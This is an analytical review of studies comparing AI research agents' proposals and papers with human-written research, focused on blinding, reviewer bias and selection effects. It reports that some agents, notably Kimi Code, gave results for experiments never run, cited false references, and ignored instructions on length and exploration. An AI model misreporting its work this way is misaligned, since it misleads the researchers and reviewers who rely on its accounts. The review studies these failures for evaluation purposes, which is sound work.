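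Zhong and colleagues' *IdeaTaste* compares proposals by AI agents with papers from 2026 in four areas of computing research, mainly by measuring similarity. The agents could search only literature published through 2025, and their proposals matched the ideas in the 2026 papers 18% as often as those papers matched each other. But similarity is a poor guide to quality. Of the six models, Llama 4 Scout, a 2025 model from Meta, matched the most human ideas, yet human reviewers rated it lowest.

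Those ratings come from a blinded review of 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half papers. Eleven reviewers took part, and each document got two reviews. In half of the sample, each proposal shared at least its research problem with a paper in a different batch. The table shows the average scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column leaves out Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model.

| Measure | Papers | AI proposals | Gap | Gap without Llama 4 Scout |
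|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 | 11.3 | 6.3 |
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 | 4.3 | −1.3 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 | 8.7 | 3.2 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 | 11.6 | 9.9 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 | 20.3 | 17.4 |
| Overall rating | 49.5 | 38.5 | 10.9 | 7.7 |

Reviewers rated expected success by picking one of five probability ranges. The average for AI proposals falls in the 30–50% range, and the average for papers is just below the 50–70% range. The 20-point gap therefore corresponds to roughly 16 percentage points of probability.

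The papers' average overall rating was not especially high either, about halfway between "marginally below" and "marginally above" the standard for acceptance. The gap between the papers and the AI proposals, which scored 38.5, is about one point on the original scale from 0 to 10. Without the papers' rating for comparison, readers might take 38.5 as a sign that the proposals were far worse than real research.

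Individual documents also varied a lot. In one matched pair, the paper and the proposal both suggested making an AI scientist try to disprove its own hypotheses before accepting them. A reviewer gave both the same overall rating but thought the AI version was more likely to succeed. A reviewer who guessed that an AI had written another paper gave it the lowest possible score for soundness.

### Whether the reviewers were blind

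Reviewers could guess "real paper" or "AI-generated", or say they could not tell. They called 86.5% of the AI proposals and 39.1% of the real papers AI-generated. Zhong and colleagues do not report how many of the remaining answers were "real paper" and how many were undecided, but these two figures are enough to bound the blinding index.

| Source | If all other answers were "real paper" | If all other answers were "cannot tell" |
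|---|---|---|
| AI proposals | 0.865 − 0.135 = 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Papers | 0.609 − 0.391 = 0.22 | −0.39 |

The index is thus at least 0.73 for AI work and at most 0.22 for human work. Reviewers tended to suspect AI, giving that answer in 63% of reviews although only half of the documents were AI proposals. The share of proposals they called AI was 0.47 higher than the share of papers they called AI, close to the difference of 0.51 for Liu and colleagues' reviewers.

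These guesses allow an estimate of how much of the gap bias could explain. If suspecting AI authorship affects ratings as much as an AI label does, the remaining bias is the label effect multiplied by 0.47. To explain the whole gap, the label effect would have to be 23 points out of 100 for overall rating and 43 points for expected success. The largest penalty that Leysen and colleagues' AI reviewers gave agent-run experiments was 0.48 points out of 10, which would explain only about 2 points of the 11-point gap in overall rating. Human reviewers may react more strongly, but bias against AI is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

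Reviewers probably did not recognize the AI proposals by poor quality. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals scored higher than the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, yet reviewers labeled 87.5% of them as AI. Llama 4 Scout's proposals scored much worse, and reviewers labeled 81% of them as AI. Each model contributed only 16 proposals, so these comparisons are rough.

### Whether the papers and proposals were comparable

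Reviewers saw a title, an abstract and a five-part summary covering contribution type, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A language model wrote each summary from the abstract, with instructions to leave out results and any names the authors had invented. Zhong and colleagues don't report removing results or invented names from the abstracts themselves.

This matters most for expected success, where the gap is largest. The abstract of a finished paper usually includes results, which a proposal cannot, and a reviewer who reads that a method cut errors by a third has good reason to expect it to succeed. Showing reviewers only the summaries would have been fairer. Zhong and colleagues could also check whether papers with results in their abstracts scored higher on expected success than the other papers.

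Researchers had tested the ideas in the papers and selected those with results worth releasing, whereas the proposals were not filtered this way and each agent had at most 20 steps to produce one. Suppose researchers publish the best of every three ideas they try, and ideas differ in expected success with a standard deviation of 25 points. Selection would then raise the papers' average by 0.85 × 25, or about 21 points, as large as the whole gap. The one-in-three rate and the 25-point spread are invented, and researchers can't always tell which idea is best, but the effect could be substantial.

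Zhong and colleagues call the human level a reference line for where research went, and do not present the papers as a matched human group. They note that some of the papers had help from AI, so reviewers may have correctly recognised AI prose in a few of their "wrong" guesses. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The review is good evidence that first drafts from such models look less promising than published work, but it can't show how the best agents compare with researchers who are also writing proposals.

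Comparing documents with and without a counterpart gives some information about the choice of idea. The gap in expected success was 15 points for proposals and papers with a counterpart and 26 points for those without. Zhong and colleagues conclude that proposals unlike any published paper are weaker ideas rather than opportunities that people overlooked. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because the 11-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points if single ratings have a standard deviation of 28 points (an assumed figure).

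### A double-blind comparison of medical papers

Comparing finished papers avoids having results on only one side. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Medical AI Scientist*, asked ten experts to rate 20 papers on detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. An AI system had written five without human help. The other 15 were well-cited human papers from MICCAI, ISBI and BIBM, three conferences on medical imaging and biomedical computing. The researchers removed the original templates, fonts and layouts from the human papers but kept the core content.

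The experts gave the AI and human papers broadly similar scores for novelty, coherence, clarity and reproducibility. The AI papers scored slightly lower on how thoroughly the experiments covered the question, at 3.44 out of 5 compared with 3.68 for the human papers.

With only five AI papers, neither the similarity nor the gap is certain. If the true quality of papers varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and every expert rated all 20 papers, the margin of error on the 0.24-point gap is about 0.4 points. All five AI papers also came from one system working on one task, so they are weak evidence about AI papers in general.

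The blinding may also have been weak. Each expert had published on AI in healthcare for more than five years, and Wu and colleagues preferred highly cited human papers, which these experts had probably read. A reviewer who remembers a paper's method can recognise it even with the layout removed. Asking the experts which papers they recognised would have made the result easier to interpret.

In the study, the AI papers' average score of 4.60 out of 10 came from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool that reviews manuscripts, rather than the experts. The same tool gave the human papers 4.86, 4.06 and 3.74, depending on the conference.

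Wu and colleagues also say that their system sometimes designs a method too complicated to implement, and that the code may then use a simpler version without this being reported. Someone who read only the paper could not detect the change, however well the organisers had hidden whether a human or an AI produced the work.

### What finished papers hide

A research report can look sound even when the analyst's choices determined its conclusion. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave AI agents different personas and had them analyse the same data on the same question. The agents often reached opposite conclusions, yet 78% of their reports passed review by a majority of independent human experts. One of the datasets, on immigration, had already been analysed by 42 human teams, and the agents reproduced 72% of the difference between human analysts with opposing ideologies.

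The study also used agents to map the range of plausible analyses of the immigration data. The most extreme 5% of that range contained 13.5% of the human analyses, almost three times the share expected if people had chosen at random from the range. A team's final report does not show whether it searched for an extreme result, but a log of the analyses it tried might.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how access to a paper's code and logs affects its reviews. The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, for a total of 117. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer scored the manuscripts alone. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code and logs.

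| Work | Manuscript only | With code and logs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | −0.85 |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | −0.42 |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | −0.86 |
| Human submissions to ICLR 2025 | 5.42 | Not tested | |

When reviewers saw only the manuscripts, they scored Claude Code's papers as high as the average human submission. The scores fell by 0.85 points when reviewers could also see the code and logs, but Zhang and colleagues did not test human papers this way. Human code contains mistakes too, and if human papers lost the same number of points, Claude Code's papers would still be level with them.

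The code and logs may not account for the whole drop, because the reviewers changed as well. The Stanford tool and the three agents may differ in strictness, and each agent reviewed its own papers as well as the others'. A cleaner test would have the same reviewers score some papers with the code and logs and some without, for both human and AI work.

The Stanford tool also distinguishes poorly between accepted and rejected papers. Human reviewers at ICLR scored accepted papers 1.52 points higher than rejected ones on average, but the tool scored them only 0.25 points higher. Zhang and colleagues therefore read each of the tool's reviews and decided whether it amounted to acceptance. By that standard, the tool accepted 76% of the papers that ICLR accepted and 52% of those that ICLR rejected. At the conference's acceptance rate of 32%, the tool would accept about 60% of all submissions, which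 serves as the human baseline.

The tool accepted 41% of Claude Code's papers, for a baseline-adjusted score of about 69%. Codex got 22% and Kimi Code 8%. Claude Code therefore equals human researchers on average score but is well behind them on acceptance, though both comparisons use the same reviews. Zhang and colleagues' expectations could have affected the second result unless they hid the source of each review while sorting.

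### Checking papers against their files

The study's strongest evidence comes from comparing each paper with the agent's files. Two of the researchers inspected every paper together and found problems.

| Problem | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results or settings did not match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too little evidence for the claims | 26% | 41% | 82% |
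| Experiments did not follow the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

The first two rows depend little on opinion, since a number in a paper either matches the output file or does not. Knowing that an AI wrote the paper could make someone search harder for mismatches, but it could not create them. The third row requires more interpretation, closer to research judgment. It includes papers that used only one small dataset where the field expects several, and papers that ran a comparison once when the outcome depends on chance.

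Codex planned about six experiments per paper and mostly reported them honestly, but it often called the work a pilot study and went no further. Kimi Code planned about 13, more than it could complete, and sometimes reported results for experiments it had never run. An expert grading only the decisions in the log might prefer Kimi Code's plans, so graders also need to know whether the agent carried them out.

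A lack of computing power does not seem to explain the weak experiments. When Zhang and colleagues gave Codex faster processors, its average score was 4.26, compared with 4.51 on the slower ones. However, Claude Code ran on Opus 4.6 and Codex on GPT-5.4, which were not the latest models, and newer ones may design better experiments.

### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues studied research judgment more directly, but without blinding. They used shadow evaluations, in which an agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade its answer. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

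The study took one question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The second was how to detect when a model for tabular data has become less accurate because its data have changed. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra money for GPUs.

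The authors rejected both of the agents' papers, rating them 2 and 1 overall on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 4 for quality, and 3 and 2 for originality. The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing most technical problems themselves. The authors also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

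Kirgis and colleagues then read the logs to find out what had gone wrong. They identified five kinds of failure:

- **Judging when the evidence was good enough.** The agent on the personality question planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It had intended to compare three methods and dropped the other two when the first gave some basic positive results.
- **Solving problems creatively.** AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious flaws in the drafts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing a better experiment.
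- **Backtracking.** The agent on the tabular data question rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. It had 110 hours left, but it never tried a fundamentally different one.
- **Using resources.** Both agents spent less than half of their money for model use. In a repeat of the tabular data task, GPT-5.6 Sol spent all of it in just over two days and had almost 100 hours left.
- **Following instructions.** Both papers were longer than the agents' instructions allowed, and the agents ignored rules on how long to explore.

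The tabular data agent made a larger version of the mistake in the sorting example. After several weak tests failed, it concluded that no detector based on the model's internal workings could do better than existing methods. One grader called this "a huge leap".

A software fault may have contributed to some of these failures. It forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost part of its memory of the project at each restart. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the two papers were similarly poor. GPT-5.6 Sol also showed many of the same weaknesses with different software.

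### The case for unblinded experts

Kirgis and colleagues give several reasons for using graders who know the source. The original authors understand the question better than a conference reviewer who has only a few hours and may not notice that a finding is wrong or already known. Conference decisions are also very inconsistent. Finally, the team thought the agents' papers were so poor that bias could not have changed the verdict. The team released the reviews and invited other experts to judge the work.

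The last argument is convincing for the rejections. The papers would have needed two and three more points out of 6 to reach the upper half of the scale. None of the experiments on human reviewers of code or research found a label effect nearly that large.

Expertise is a good reason to have a paper's authors grade an agent's attempt at the same question, but it doesn't justify telling them the source. Although they would recognise their own paper, they could grade other people's attempts alongside the agent's without knowing which is which. The main obstacle is the cost of paying researchers to make those attempts.

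Bias is a greater concern when reading the logs. Ten of the 12 collaborators the team surveyed beforehand expected the agents to take shortcuts, and people who expect shortcuts may notice them more readily. Some of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The graders also co-authored the evaluation and knew how their own approach to the question had turned out, so they may have judged the agents' choices with hindsight.

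Kirgis and colleagues disclose most of these problems. Their expectations did not determine every finding, since nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on technical errors, and the agents did not.

An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper offers some independent support. It never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same criticisms as the authors. But it might have rejected any paper, and giving it the two original human papers would have been an easy way to check.

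### What a blinded human baseline could change

A human baseline would affect some of these findings much more than others.

| Finding | Evidence | What a blinded human baseline could change |
|---|---|---|
| AI proposals seem less likely to succeed than papers | Blinded ratings, but only the papers had results | The size of the gap, and possibly its direction |
| The agents' papers got 2/6 and 1/6 | Ratings by experts who knew the source | Whether researchers would do better in six days |
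| The agents gave up on ideas too early | Unblinded reading of logs | Whether this is worse than what people do |
| The agents left half of their money unspent | Spending records | Whether this is unusual |
| Results did not match the files in 77% of Kimi Code's papers | Comparison with files | Very little |
| Results did not match the files in 5% of Codex's papers | Comparison with files | Whether Codex is more or less careful than people |

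The comparison with conference papers is especially uncertain. The original authors worked on their questions for months, and nobody knows what rating another researcher's paper would get after six days of work. If that rating were also a 2, the agents' papers would still deserve rejection, but the study would no longer be evidence that agents have worse judgment than people. In METR's study of code changes, adding a human baseline reduced the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments by about a third.

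The finding that agents draw conclusions from weak tests is more likely to hold up, because the strongest experts in TasteVal were also more careful about random variation than Claude Fable 5.1 was.

Kirgis and colleagues could test most of this by extending their method. They could give each question to three researchers for six days, convert the human and agent logs to a common format, and ask the original authors to grade them all without knowing the source. At 60 hours per person and $119 an hour, the experts' rate in TasteVal, six human attempts would cost about $43,000. Six attempts are too few for a precise comparison, but they might show whether researchers also abandon their most ambitious ideas on the first day.
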